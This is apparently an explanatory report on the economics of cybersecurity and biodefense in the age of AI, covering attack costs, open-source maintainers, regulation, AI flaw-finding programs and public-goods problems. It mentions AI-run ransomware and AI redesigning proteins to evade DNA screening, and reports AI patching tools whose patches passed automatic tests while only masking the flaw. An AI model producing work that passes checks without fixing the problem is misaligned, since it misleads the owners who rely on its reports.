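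A made-up example shows why this protected small firms. Suppose an attack on one of them has a 10 percent chance of bringing in $5,000, for an average return of $500. If the attack takes two days of a skilled person's time, worth $1,000 in total, it isn't worth attempting. If an AI agent can do the work for $50, the attack becomes profitable, even though the firm's defenses haven't changed.

The firm's own calculation should then change too. If its chance of a breach rises from 1 percent to 10 percent, and the loss would still be $1 million, the Gordon-Loeb ceiling rises from about $3,700 to $37,000. Neglecting security made sense at the lower risk but is now a mistake, which the firm may not realize until somebody attacks it.

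Murphy and Stone expect AI to remove the other protections as well. It can guide people who lack technical training and make attackers harder to identify, which weakens the threat of arrest. It also shortens the time between when a fix is published and when attacks begin on systems that haven't installed it. A trailing-edge firm that catches up with today's best practice may therefore still install fixes too slowly.

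They doubt that such firms can recover quickly after an attack. Victims tend to raise security spending sharply, but if many do so at once, they will compete for the same few specialists. Reorganizing old systems can also take years. Long before the 2017 theft, an Equifax audit found eight weaknesses in how the company handled patches. It recommended automatic patching and a complete list of the company's systems. Equifax set deadlines for these changes but had not made them by the time of the theft.

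### How many firms are neglecting security?

As evidence of widespread neglect, Murphy and Stone cite the 2025 edition of the British survey. Only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 percent used two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), and 19 percent had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year. In the 2025/2026 edition, use of two-factor authentication rose to 47 percent, but the share with an update policy was only slightly higher, at 34 percent, and the share training staff was still 19 percent.

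Security practices differ greatly by business size. Among large businesses, 90 percent require two-factor authentication and 84 percent provide training, compared with 43 and 14 percent of micro businesses, the smallest group. Because there are so many micro businesses, the national average mostly reflects their practices and is a poor guide to the share of the country's computers or data that is badly protected.

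The patching figure may also make small firms look worse than they are. A shop that uses a phone, a laptop and an online accounting service may get updates automatically without a patching policy, and 48 percent of all businesses pay an outside company for security. But a firm can also have a two-week policy and not follow it. Equifax staff had instructions to install the patch but missed one application.

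The survey doesn't show the predicted surge in attacks. The share of businesses that reported a breach or attack was the same as a year earlier, and the share reporting ransomware fell from 3 percent to 1 percent. But the interviews took place between August and December 2025, before the release of the models that caused the most alarm in 2026.

Later evidence is more worrying, though it comes from individual cases. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) conclude that the skill needed to attack has dropped sharply and that the short-term effect favors attackers. They report that an AI model carried out an entire ransomware operation in July 2026, the first documented case. Drawing on AI companies' misuse reports, they also find that criminals and spies mostly use the models to work faster and rarely for new kinds of attack. That is roughly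 what Murphy and Stone would expect, since their argument requires only that attacks be cheap, and old methods still work on firms that don't install patches.

### Could AI rescue the firms that fell behind?

AI will help trailing-edge firms too, and Murphy and Stone describe how it might. AI can write fixes faster, but writing them is seldom the slow step. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, says suppliers meet its deadline for fixing about 97 percent of the flaws it reports. The long delay comes afterwards, before customers install the fix.

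AI can also check new code before anyone uses it. Murphy and Stone expect this to favor defenders in the long run, but most code in use predates such checks. They reported in 2025 that AI was much worse at reworking old programs than at writing new ones, though newer models may have narrowed the gap. They are more hopeful about tools that keep a current list of a firm's machines and software. Such a tool might have found the application that Equifax forgot. They also expect AI that monitors network traffic to eventually give defenders a decisive advantage.

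Every firm's network is different, and somebody has to connect the tools to it, pay to run them and make sure that an update doesn't stop the business. Firms that lag behind will benefit with the least effort when a supplier improves its own product and delivers the update automatically.

A firm might still decide that prevention costs more than the occasional breach. Murphy and Stone reply that specialists may be unavailable after a wave of attacks, that repairs take a long time, and that other people suffer too. The first two points give a firm a self-interested reason to act sooner, but they won't persuade one that has little to lose. That leaves the harm to others, which such a firm has no financial reason to prevent unless somebody else changes its incentives.

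Their advice to firms is mostly about management. They want firms to give one senior person the authority to order security changes and to record how long patches take to reach every machine. They also want firms to list all their systems, check suppliers' security records before signing contracts, and start using AI to review code. Much of this is cheap compared with replacing old software, but it requires a manager who thinks the problem deserves some attention.

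### The volunteers behind shared software

The incentives are weakest for many maintainers of open-source software, which anyone may read, use and change for free. Maintainers decide which changes go into a program and release new versions. Murphy and Stone point out that a few volunteers or poorly funded developers often maintain code that runs on millions of systems.

Suppose a flaw in such a library would cost its maintainer $5,000 in lost time and reputation, and would cost users $5 million. With a 10 percent chance of a breach, the Gordon-Loeb ceiling on security spending is about $184 counting only the maintainer's losses, and about $184,000 counting everyone's. The maintainer isn't being careless, and may already be giving away hundreds of hours of work a year, but almost all the benefit of further work would go to users.

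AI has made finding possible flaws much cheaper, but somebody still has to check them. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) divide the total cost into the costs of producing a report, confirming that the flaw is real, showing that it matters, preparing a fix, and reviewing and releasing that fix. They argue that AI has moved the bottleneck from producing reports to the later stages. In open source, the number of reports can grow as fast as AI can produce them, while maintainers' time and funding stay the same.

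A bad report costs its sender very little. At the prices Pesoli and colleagues quote for the model Claude Opus 4.6, a report costs $1.25 if the model reads 200,000 tokens (pieces of words) and writes 10,000. If a maintainer whose time is worth $75 an hour needs two hours to check each report, a hundred reports would cost the senders $125 and the maintainer $15,000 worth of time. If only five describe real flaws, the maintainer spends $3,000 worth of time for each real flaw found, before starting on a fix.

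This is an externality like the ones above, except that the burden comes from people trying to improve security. The sender may hope for a reward or public credit, and loses almost nothing if the report is wrong.

Better reports would help a great deal. If half of the hundred reports were genuine, checking them would cost $300 per real flaw. A report that includes a working test and a proposed fix takes less time to check, and Pesoli and colleagues expect reports with good evidence to become more valuable as weak ones become easier to produce. But even with a perfect report, the maintainer has to make sure the fix doesn't break programs that depend on the library.

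OpenUK, a British organization for open technology, criticizes the vulnerability totals that AI companies publish as largely self-reported and hard to compare. It cites Anthropic's estimate of 6,202 serious flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. That would be about six per project, which a company with a security team could manage but which might take one volunteer months of evenings to fix. Programs that give maintainers AI tools can reduce this work if the maintainers have time to use them.

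Companies that rely on a library could pay for its upkeep, and some do, but each is tempted to free ride on the others.

### What laws, lawsuits and insurers can change

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, makes sellers of software and connected devices more responsible for the security of their products. Under its timetable, since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. Most other duties start on December 11, 2027, when manufacturers will have to design products securely and fix vulnerabilities during a support period, usually of at least five years. Security updates will generally have to be free and, where suitable, install automatically unless the user opts out. Fines for breaking the main rules can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of a company's worldwide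 sales, whichever is higher.

In late 2026, the Act requires companies to report attacks but doesn't yet require their products to be secure. Even after 2027, most of the new duties won't cover products already on the market unless the manufacturer changes them substantially, so a twenty-year-old factory program will probably stay as it is.

The Act exempts volunteers who publish open-source software without making a business of it. Foundations that support such software for commercial use have lighter duties and don't face fines. A manufacturer that builds a free library into its product is responsible for the finished product. If it finds a flaw in the library, it must tell the maintainer and share any fix it has written. This makes some of the companies that profit from the library do part of the work of securing it, though it doesn't require them to pay the maintainer.

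Lawsuits can also make a firm bear losses that would otherwise fall on others. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. It allows people to claim for injury, damaged property and destroyed personal data without proving negligence, but it doesn't let a business recover lost sales.

Murphy and Stone want people to have the right to sue when a firm loses their data after failing to take reasonable precautions. They also want legislation to define reasonable precautions, so that firms know the minimum and governments can raise it. California already gives people a limited right to sue. In the earlier example, full liability would raise the firm's ceiling from $37,000 to $184,000, but only if it could pay $4 million in damages on top of its own $1 million loss. A firm worth $1 million can't lose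 more than that. Small firms may not know they could be sued, and Murphy and Stone suggest government-subsidized security audits for them.

Insurers can set conditions without a new law. In the British survey, 47 percent of businesses had some insurance against cyber risks, though only 10 percent had a separate policy for them. One charity told DSIT and the Home Office that insurance would be "prohibitively expensive" without Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate covering five basic protections, including patching. Customers can apply similar pressure. A small technology firm said it was looking into the certificate only because clients were asking for it.

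The share of large businesses with the certificate rose from 21 to 35 percent in a year, and the share of small ones from 5 to 12 percent. Still, only 5 percent of all businesses have it. Just 15 percent of businesses check the risks from their immediate suppliers, so most small suppliers are probably never asked about their security.

Insurance also works poorly when one flaw can affect many clients, as Anderson and Moore described twenty years ago. An insurer can cover 1,000 clients who each have a separate 1 percent chance of a breach each year, because it can expect about ten claims. If all 1,000 depend on the same software, a single flaw could produce 1,000 claims at once. The insurer must then charge more or exclude such events, and fewer firms buy cover. Insurance is therefore least reliable for flaws in widely shared software, where the harm to others is also greatest.

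### The part of security that nobody owns

A bank's protection of its own server is mainly a private good. The bank pays for it and saves money from it, though other people get some of the benefit. A published fix to an open-source library is much closer to a public good, since anyone can install it for free.

The third premise explains why the bank will protect the server, but not who will pay to check the library the server runs on. Murphy and Stone justify public subsidies for small firms' security on the same grounds, describing reliable and secure digital services as a public good that the market fails to provide.

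Private money can still pay for part of the library's security. Suppose a flaw in the library would cost one large bank $10 million and a million other users $1,000 each. The bank may well pay for a security review, which would benefit everyone else too. But it will decide how thorough the review should be based on its own $10 million loss, which is about 1 percent of the total.

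## What AI security tools have done for system owners

The American government and three large AI companies have recently paid for some of the searches for software flaws that volunteer maintainers can't afford and that a single bank has too little reason to fund. Their programs are the best test so far of the fourth and fifth premises, that AI turns money into defensive labor and that defenders can act on what the AI finds. The programs have found thousands of real flaws. Far fewer have been fixed, and the published results don't include how many computers have the fixes installed.

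### The steps between a flaw and a protected computer

Suppose an AI tool reads the code of a library that opens image files and flags a line that might let an attacker take over the program with a specially made image. Somebody must confirm the suspected flaw, usually by showing that it makes the program fail. A programmer or another AI tool then writes a patch and tests whether it removes the flaw without breaking anything else. After the maintainer releases a new version, every owner whose computer uses the library must install it or wait for a supplier to include it in an update.

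Fixing a flaw on a given computer takes six steps: discovery, confirmation, patch writing, testing, release and installation. If 80 percent of the flaws that reach each step get through it, only about 26 percent of all flaws are fixed. A tool that discovered every flaw would raise that to 33 percent, whereas getting 95 percent through every step would raise it to 74 percent.

AI has helped system owners most by finding vulnerabilities. In January 2026 the maintainers of OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, announced 12 previously unknown flaws in one security release. The company AISLE says its AI system found all 12, and Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026) quotes its account with approval. OpenSSL is unusually well maintained, so its developers could deal with the reports.

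### Why owners might gain more than attackers

Bruce Schneier sets out an optimistic case in CSO's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026). Attackers can use a flaw only until someone patches it, and the patch is permanent. Software companies have the source code, the version that programmers write and read, while an attacker may have only the finished product. Developers can also use AI tools to catch flaws before they release a program, so customers never have to install fixes for them. Schneier imagines networks where AI agents constantly search for flaws, patch them and share what they find.

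He attaches several conditions to this future. He expects AI to become good enough to find flaws in finished products, which would make access to the source code less of an advantage. Open-source software offers no such advantage, because attackers can read the code too. Thieves can also steal private code. After one such theft from several companies, the owners had to find their flaws before the thieves did. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, used its own AI tool while investigating the theft and verified more than 100 serious flaws in two days, according to Help Net Security's *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities*.

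Schneier is less sure that AI can fix flaws as easily as it finds them, because a good patch requires a broader understanding of the program. He says nobody yet knows how quickly AI can produce reliable updates or how quickly customers can install them.

### Finding flaws and writing patches

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a research arm of the US military, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to test how well AI systems could find and patch software flaws. In the final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help, searching open-source software in which the organizers had planted flaws. Each team had $85,000 worth of computing and $50,000 in credits for AI models, and earned more points for a working patch than for finding a flaw.

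DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now reports that teams found 86 percent of the planted flaws (54 of 63) and patched 68 percent (43 of 63). The page also describes the 68 percent as a share of the flaws identified, but the teams patched 80 percent of those. The figures people usually quote, 77 percent found and 61 percent patched, come from DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* and are based on a total of 70 planted flaws, which the organizers later corrected to 63.

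Even the corrected scores were much higher than in the semifinal a year earlier, when teams found 37 percent of the planted flaws and patched 25 percent. Patches took an average of 45 minutes, and each successful task cost about $152. But the totals include every flaw that any of the seven teams found or patched, so an owner who runs only one team's tool can expect lower rates.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analyzed the contest in *SoK*. Several of them work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team. They found that fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs until it fails, could detect 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The teams' systems found 22 that fuzzing missed, which the researchers attribute mostly to language models. Reliability mattered as much as skill. The systems that finished second and third stopped working partway through, and a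 system that applied only basic techniques without breaking down would have finished in the top three.

Testing patches proved harder than the patching score suggests. Zhang and colleagues gave two AI patching tools the planted flaws, along with proof that each flaw was real. One tool produced 53 patches that passed every automatic test, but human reviewers rejected 20 of them. They also rejected 26 of the other tool's 57. Some patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause. For example, when a program could repeat a task forever, a common mistake was to limit the number of repetitions without correcting the error that caused them. Another patch stopped an image program from crashing but made it show the wrong colors along the edges of pictures.

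The AI models for this experiment cost $341. Checking the patches by hand took two person-weeks, which would cost about $6,000 at $75 an hour. The tools used a model from February 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. But an owner still needs a way to recognize wrong patches, and the automatic tests in this experiment couldn't do it.

The teams also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these soon after the final, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with patches for 12. Neither source reports how many patches the maintainers adopted.

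Google has separate AI tools for finding and repairing software flaws. Big Sleep, introduced in November 2024, searches widely used software for unknown flaws. By August 2025, Google had announced 20 that it had found. In one case, Google's analysts saw signs that attackers were preparing to exploit a flaw in the database program SQLite, but they couldn't identify the flaw. Big Sleep found it, and Techzine reported that Google called this the first time an AI agent had directly prevented an attack of this kind. Outsiders can confirm that the flaw existed, but the claim that attackers were preparing to use it rests on Google's private intelligence.

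Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the repair tool CodeMender had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in its first six months. The tool tests each patch before a person sees it, which spares reviewers the obvious failures. Discovery tools can now find far more vulnerabilities than CodeMender had fixed.

### From reports to fixes

In Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, selected companies use Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws, and Anthropic uses it to search open-source software that others maintain. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May the roughly 50 partner companies had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by their own count. Anthropic didn't publish how many of these the partners had patched, and outsiders can't check the total while the details remain secret.

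Among the partners, Mozilla reported finding and fixing 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, reported finding 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of which it considered serious.

Much more public information is available about the open-source part. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had 37,966 candidate flaws. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009, or 94 percent, to be real. That count includes flaws that someone else had already reported and some that maintainers don't consider worth fixing. The firms' time is the main limit, and Anthropic says that many confirmed flaws are still unreported.

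Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects. About 1,900 had gone through outside review, and the other 3,200 went directly to maintainers and may include false alarms. Maintainers had patched 629 of the reported flaws, or 12 percent. In May the share was 6 percent (97 of 1,596), according to figures quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026).

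In May, Anthropic said the number of known patches was low because most reports were recent, some maintainers fixed flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked the company to slow down. The first explanation became weaker over the summer. Even if all 629 patches known by November were for the 1,596 flaws reported by May, 967 of those flaws would still have had no known patch after more than five months. Anthropic's average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw therefore can't describe the typical report, and presumably covers only flaws that maintainers did patch.

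Outside critics doubt some of the figures. In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking readers to trust it without details. Anthropic also publishes a ledger of individual findings, which it reveals gradually. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found 202 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger in September, while Anthropic's summary gave 421 as patched. By November the ledger had 217 and the summary had 629, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). An incomplete ledger could explain the gap, but outsiders can't use the ledger to confirm the larger number. VulnCheck, where Garrity works, sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in the subject too.

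The severity ratings are also uncertain. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. An overloaded maintainer therefore can't rely on Claude's ratings to decide what to fix first. When Anthropic gave maintainers a tool that sends findings with less outside checking, the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

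OpenAI's Daybreak, which began in May 2026, puts more emphasis on repair. One part, Patch the Planet, pays security researchers to check findings, remove duplicates and test patches before they contact a maintainer. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page lists 65 open-source projects, 1,885 issues and 661 patches. Maintainers had accepted 458 of the patches, or 69 percent, which is equal to 24 percent of the number of issues. The 24 percent isn't comparable with Glasswing's 12 percent, because Daybreak's "issues" may include minor ones or false alarms, one patch may fix several, and projects that volunteered to take part probably have more time for the work. Still, it makes sense that a maintainer would accept a tested patch more readily than a report with no fix.

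The other part of Daybreak helps companies search their own code for flaws. In June, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reported that its Codex Security tool had scanned more than 30,000 codebases. Human reviewers had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and software had judged more than 500,000 to be fixed. The larger number is hard to interpret because a code change can make a warning disappear without removing the flaw. OpenAI hasn't published an independent check of either number.

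| Program | Found | Confirmed | Patched | Installed | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge, planted flaws | 54 of 63 | 54, by the organizers | 43 | Not applicable | Seven teams, and later anyone |
| Big Sleep, to August 2025 | 20 announced | No separate total | No total found | No figure | Google |
| Glasswing, open source, to November 2026 | 37,966 candidates | 6,009 | 629 | No figure | Anthropic, with six outside firms reviewing |
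| Daybreak, open source | 1,885 issues | No separate total | 458 accepted | No figure | Researchers and maintainers of 65 projects |

Companies that search their own code for vulnerabilities appear to fix them faster than open-source projects do. In its first three weeks, Anthropic's Claude Security tool helped business customers patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says the difference is largely because these companies can change their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Both sets of numbers come from Anthropic, and the two groups may have different kinds of flaws. Still, the result supports the fifth premise for companies that write their own software and have staff to maintain it.

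### Waiting for installation

In October 2026 the developers of Linux, the operating system on much of the world's servers, fixed a serious flaw that an Anthropic employee had reported. Most owners get Linux from a distributor such as Ubuntu or Red Hat, which prepares its own update. On October 31, about two weeks after the original fix, both distributors still listed their versions as vulnerable, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). A researcher's scan had found about 2.1 million servers running an optional networking feature that could let an attacker exploit the flaw. In the meantime, owners could protect themselves by turning the feature off or adding a firewall rule, but only if they knew about the flaw.

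These delays limit the benefit of writing patches faster. Suppose a maintainer takes two weeks to fix a flaw, a distributor takes another two weeks, and an owner takes 30 days to test and install the update. The owner's computer is exposed for 58 days. If AI cuts the maintainer's part to one day, the computer is still exposed for 45 days, and an attacker can study the published fix for the last 30.

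Owners have good reason to test an update before installing it, because a bad one can shut down the business. The same concern applies to AI that acts by itself. Withers (2025) observes in *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, that attackers lose less than defenders when an AI tool fails. An attacker can try again, but a hospital may have to cancel operations if its tool disconnects the wrong machine.

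Schneier suggests that AI could shorten this testing by trying an update on a simulated copy of the owner's system. Making the update smaller is another way to shorten testing. IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell program rewrites each fix to suit the older version of a library that a customer already uses, so the customer doesn't have to upgrade everything else. The companies say they have fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in Java libraries. According to Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026), they haven't named the libraries or said how serious the flaws were. Owners outside the program have to wait for the public release.

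Cheap connected devices, such as cameras and refrigerators, often have no security team to update them, and some can't receive patches at all. For systems that will never be updated, Schneier's fallback is an AI filter that inspects incoming traffic and blocks attacks before they reach the device. The owner would still have to buy the filter and keep it running, and an attacker who got around it could still exploit the unpatched flaw.

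### Who gets the tools

Glasswing began with a group of launch partners and more than 40 other organizations, and later added about 150 in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The total is roughly 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says defenders' new methods should spread to millions.

The program's reach is wider than its membership, because Anthropic chose organizations whose software others depend on. If 200 suppliers fix their products and deliver the updates automatically, their customers benefit without using AI themselves. Customers who run an old version or have configured the product badly benefit much less.

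Public AI models can also find many flaws, and Anthropic encourages companies to start with those models. OpenAI gives its most capable security models only to defenders it has verified, and also lets security firms use its models in the services they sell. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* acknowledges that "too many defenders still lack access" to the best models. OpenAI has an interest in saying so because it sells that access, but its own restrictions support the claim. SiliconANGLE reported that one of its newer security models will not look for weak points in systems that are already in use. This makes the model harder to misuse, but also less useful to a small clinic, which writes no software and has only systems in use to test.

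OpenAI has promised $1 billion worth of subsidized AI access over six months for local governments, community banks, nonprofits and others. If 100,000 organizations shared it equally, each would get $10,000 worth, which could pay for many vulnerability searches but not for an employee to read the results and schedule the updates.

The systems from DARPA's contest are free because the contestants agreed to publish them, but they aren't yet easy to use. Zhang and colleagues point out that the contestants ran them on large groups of rented computers and could spend hundreds of dollars on each challenge. Individual developers and small teams need something that runs cheaply on one machine. DARPA and its partner agency for health research offered a further $1.4 million in prizes for adding the technology to real infrastructure software.

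### The cost of examining everything

Withers accepts that AI has so far helped defenders on balance, but he thinks rising computing costs could reverse this. Most older security tools needed so little computing that an owner could run them on every system. The most capable AI models need far more, partly because they do better when they work on a problem for longer. An owner has to protect every part of a system that an intruder might try. If the best model is expensive, the owner may not be able to afford to run it on every part, while an attacker can run it on one promising part.

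A rough calculation shows how this could happen. The teams in DARPA's final spent $359,000 examining 54 million lines of code, or about $6.65 per thousand lines. Suppose a company has 50 million lines and an attacker examines one million of them. The first row of the table uses the contest's average cost, and the other two rows use hypothetical models that cost 10 and 100 times as much.

| Cost per thousand lines | Owner examines all 50 million lines | Attacker examines 1 million lines |
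|---|---|---|
| $6.65 | about $330,000 | about $6,700 |
| $66.50 | about $3.3 million | about $67,000 |
| $665 | about $33 million | about $670,000 |

The attacker pays one-fiftieth of the owner's cost in every row. But an owner with a budget of $3.3 million can examine all of its code at the first two prices and only a tenth of it at the third. At that third price, an attacker who picks a million lines at random has a 90 percent chance of choosing code that the owner hasn't examined.

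The example assumes that the attacker finds a usable flaw in the first million lines. If only one of the 50 parts contains such a flaw, and the attacker doesn't know which, it would examine about 25 parts on average and pay half as much as the owner would. Withers's argument therefore gets weaker as owners remove flaws, much as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of searching.

Owners who use the same code could also share the cost of checking it, as they already do for other security tools. Schneier points out that attackers spread their costs too, because they can use one flaw against many targets. An owner who has checked all the code once needs to check only the changes, at least until a better model makes it worth checking the old code again.

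The most thorough searches are already expensive. Hackaday reported that in October OpenAI spent about $1.2 million worth of AI use on a single search of the Linux kernel. It found 2,300 candidate flaws and reproduced 1,700 of them, at about $700 per reproduced flaw. Such a search is affordable for a large company but not for a group of volunteers. OpenAI was far from the only one looking. During the ten-day search, other contributors patched more than 100 flaws of the same general kind.

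### Which owners are better protected

Firefox users have probably gained the most for the least effort. Mozilla controls the release process, has engineers who can judge a patch, and can send the new version directly to users' computers. Users usually only have to restart the browser, and they don't need an AI tool or a security department. The fourth and fifth premises both hold for software like this, and one supplier's work can protect millions of owners.

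Companies that write their own software have also gained, though the published numbers are counts of fixed flaws and don't measure how safe a company is. Codex Security's 500,000 fixed findings average about 17 per codebase scanned, and an attacker may still get in if one serious flaw remains.

There is little evidence so far of any change for most other owners. They depend on maintainers, who have patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported, and then on distributors and their own staff. Glasswing's discoveries are also a small share of the flaws these owners have to deal with. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of the entries published in 2026 by early November. It knew of attacks using only two of the 442. This might mean that fixes arrived in time or that attackers had easier ways in.

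As far as anyone has measured, the number of protected systems therefore does not yet match the number of owners with a reason to protect them. Making flaws easier to find has mostly helped owners whose supplier can carry a fix through all the remaining steps. The factory with a twenty-year-old control program has no such supplier, so a better AI tool would mainly give it a longer list of flaws it can't fix.

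## Why biodefense is a public good

The factory that can't fix its old control program would bear much of the losses from a break-in, so its owner has a reason to look for another remedy. In biodefense, it is often hard to find anyone in that position. Part of the sixth premise is that the people and firms who could pay for protection against disease get too little of the benefit to pay enough.

Some parts of biodefense are closer to being public goods than others. An outbreak warning from a city's health department is a public good. A dose of vaccine is a private good, because a clinic can withhold it and only one person can use it. But vaccination also has a public benefit, because the person who gets the dose may avoid infecting others.

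### Who benefits and who pays

| Function | Who benefits | Can anyone be kept out? | Who usually pays | How efforts combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosurveillance | Everyone the disease could reach | Not once the warning is public | Governments | Mostly weakest link |
| DNA-order screening | Everyone | No | DNA companies and their customers | Weakest link |
| Countermeasure development | Anyone who can get the product | Yes, through patents and secrecy | Governments and drug companies | Best shot |
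| Stockpiles | People who receive supplies, and those who rely on their work | From the supplies only | Governments and some hospitals | Total effort |
| Vaccination | The person vaccinated and that person's contacts | From the dose, but not from the reduced spread | Governments, insurers and patients | Total effort locally, weakest link for eradication |
| Clean indoor air | People in the building and those they meet later | From the building, but not from the reduced spread | Building owners and employers | Total effort |

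Surveillance is the clearest public good of the six. Barnett writes in *Infectious disease surveillance in the US and the UK* that both countries traditionally treated it as a public good, run by national or local authorities. Britain centralized the work in the late nineteenth century, while the United States still leaves much of it to the states. As diseases crossed borders more often, governments came to see surveillance as a global public good. Michaud uses the same idea to explain why most countries' surveillance systems are weak, arguing that countries acting individually fail to coordinate even though they would all benefit.

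A country can even end up worse off for warning others. In November 2021 scientists in South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and within days Britain, the European Union and the United States had restricted travel from southern Africa. The report gave other countries time to prepare, but South Africa lost visitors because of the restrictions.

The result depends heavily on where an outbreak starts, because a disease can spread unnoticed until someone there detects it. But a rich country can partly make up for weak surveillance elsewhere by testing travelers. The RAND report *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States read genetic material every day from aircraft toilet waste at ten major international airports and from the noses of 10,000 volunteers. The system is meant for a pathogen that infects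 much of the population before anyone looks ill.

Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders by checking whether the requested sequence resembles part of a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. If screening adds $5 to the cost of an order, a company that skips it can charge $5 less and still benefit from its competitors' screening. One careless company can also undo much of the protection that the others provide.

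Screening also needs regular improvement. According to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), researchers showed in late 2025 that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that most commercial screening programs missed them. Like a software patch, an improved program helps only at companies that install it. The Commission, a panel of former American officials, adds that no federal framework requires AI developers to evaluate biological risks before releasing a model. It considers the capacity to evaluate these risks a defensive technology in which the country has badly underinvested.

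Vaccine designers rely on openly published research, which would-be attackers can also read. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports a proposal for tiered access, under which only legitimate scientists could use the datasets most open to misuse. This would keep out some attackers but could slow the research defenders need.

A respirator stockpile benefits the public through the work that the wearers keep doing, although the stockpile itself looks more like private property, since only one person can wear a respirator at a time. Patel and colleagues want the United States to store enough reusable respirators for its "vital workforce", which includes people who keep hospitals, water and power running. A water company might buy respirators for its own staff, but it would base the number on its own losses from a shutdown, and most of the harm would fall on the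 city.

### Vaccination and the last country

People have little incentive to free ride on vaccination until many others are immune. If each patient passes a disease to four others when nobody is immune, it stops spreading once three-quarters of the population is immune. This assumes that people mix evenly, so that on average only one of the four contacts can then catch it. A resident who would pay $2,000 to avoid the illness, and who has a 50 percent chance of catching it, gains $1,000 from a vaccine that works perfectly, far more than the $50 a clinic visit costs in time and discomfort. But if other people's immunity has already cut the resident's risk to 2 percent, the gain is only $40, and a selfish resident stays home. Coverage can therefore stall just below the level that would end the outbreak.

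Private demand for a vaccine may never start if the disease is one that an attacker might release but hasn't. A person who valued avoiding the disease at $1 million, and had a one in 100,000 chance of catching it this year, would gain $10 from the vaccine, and could refuse to pay more than that without free riding on anyone.

Internationally, the difficulty lies with the last few countries rather than the last few people. Barrett (2004), in *Economics of eradication vs control of infectious diseases*, explains that eradication depends on the locality with the least favorable conditions, because the disease must be eliminated everywhere at the same time. He suggested that for polio this might be the Nigerian state of Kano. The disease survives wherever local immunity is too low, so extra vaccination in Sweden can't make up for a shortfall in Kano. It could if people mixed evenly across the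 world, because then only the global average would matter.

Barrett, an economist, also asked whether countries need only to coordinate, by agreeing on a joint plan, or must help one another at their own expense. Suppose nine countries can each eliminate a disease for $100 million, and each will save $300 million on vaccination and treatment if the disease disappears worldwide. Each will do its part if it trusts the rest to do theirs, so a joint plan might be enough. A tenth country, with bad roads and a civil war, would have to spend $400 million to save $50 million. Eradication would still save the ten countries $2.75 billion and cost them $1.3 billion. But the tenth has no reason to take part unless the others give it at least $350 million, and each of the nine would prefer the other eight to pay.

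Barrett (2003), in *Global Disease Eradication*, modeled this choice using epidemiology, economics and game theory. He found that coordination will not always be enough, even when the global benefits exceed the costs, and that eradication generally needs strong international institutions. Such institutions can succeed, as they did when the smallpox campaign ended the disease during the Cold War with help from both sides. Eradication also created a new need for biodefense, because countries stopped routine vaccination and most people now have no immunity. Governments therefore store vaccine in case someone releases the virus.

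One good design for a countermeasure such as a vaccine can serve the whole world, and a single rich country may gain enough from it to pay for its development alone. But a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* notes that public goods of this kind still tend to be undersupplied without coordination, because each leader would rather let another country that can afford it pay.

### Why companies don't develop countermeasures unprompted

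Consider a drug for a pathogen that has a 2 percent chance of causing an outbreak in any year. Developing it would cost a company $400 million, with a 20 percent chance of success. If it succeeded, the company could sell the drug for ten years, and an outbreak in that time would bring in $5 billion in profit.

The first difficulty is uncertain demand. Over ten years the company can expect one-fifth of an outbreak, which would earn it $1 billion if the drug works. The drug has only a 20 percent chance of working, so the company can expect to earn $200 million, half the cost of development. If the drug would prevent $200 billion worth of harm in an outbreak, its expected value to society is $8 billion, but the company would still lose money by developing it.

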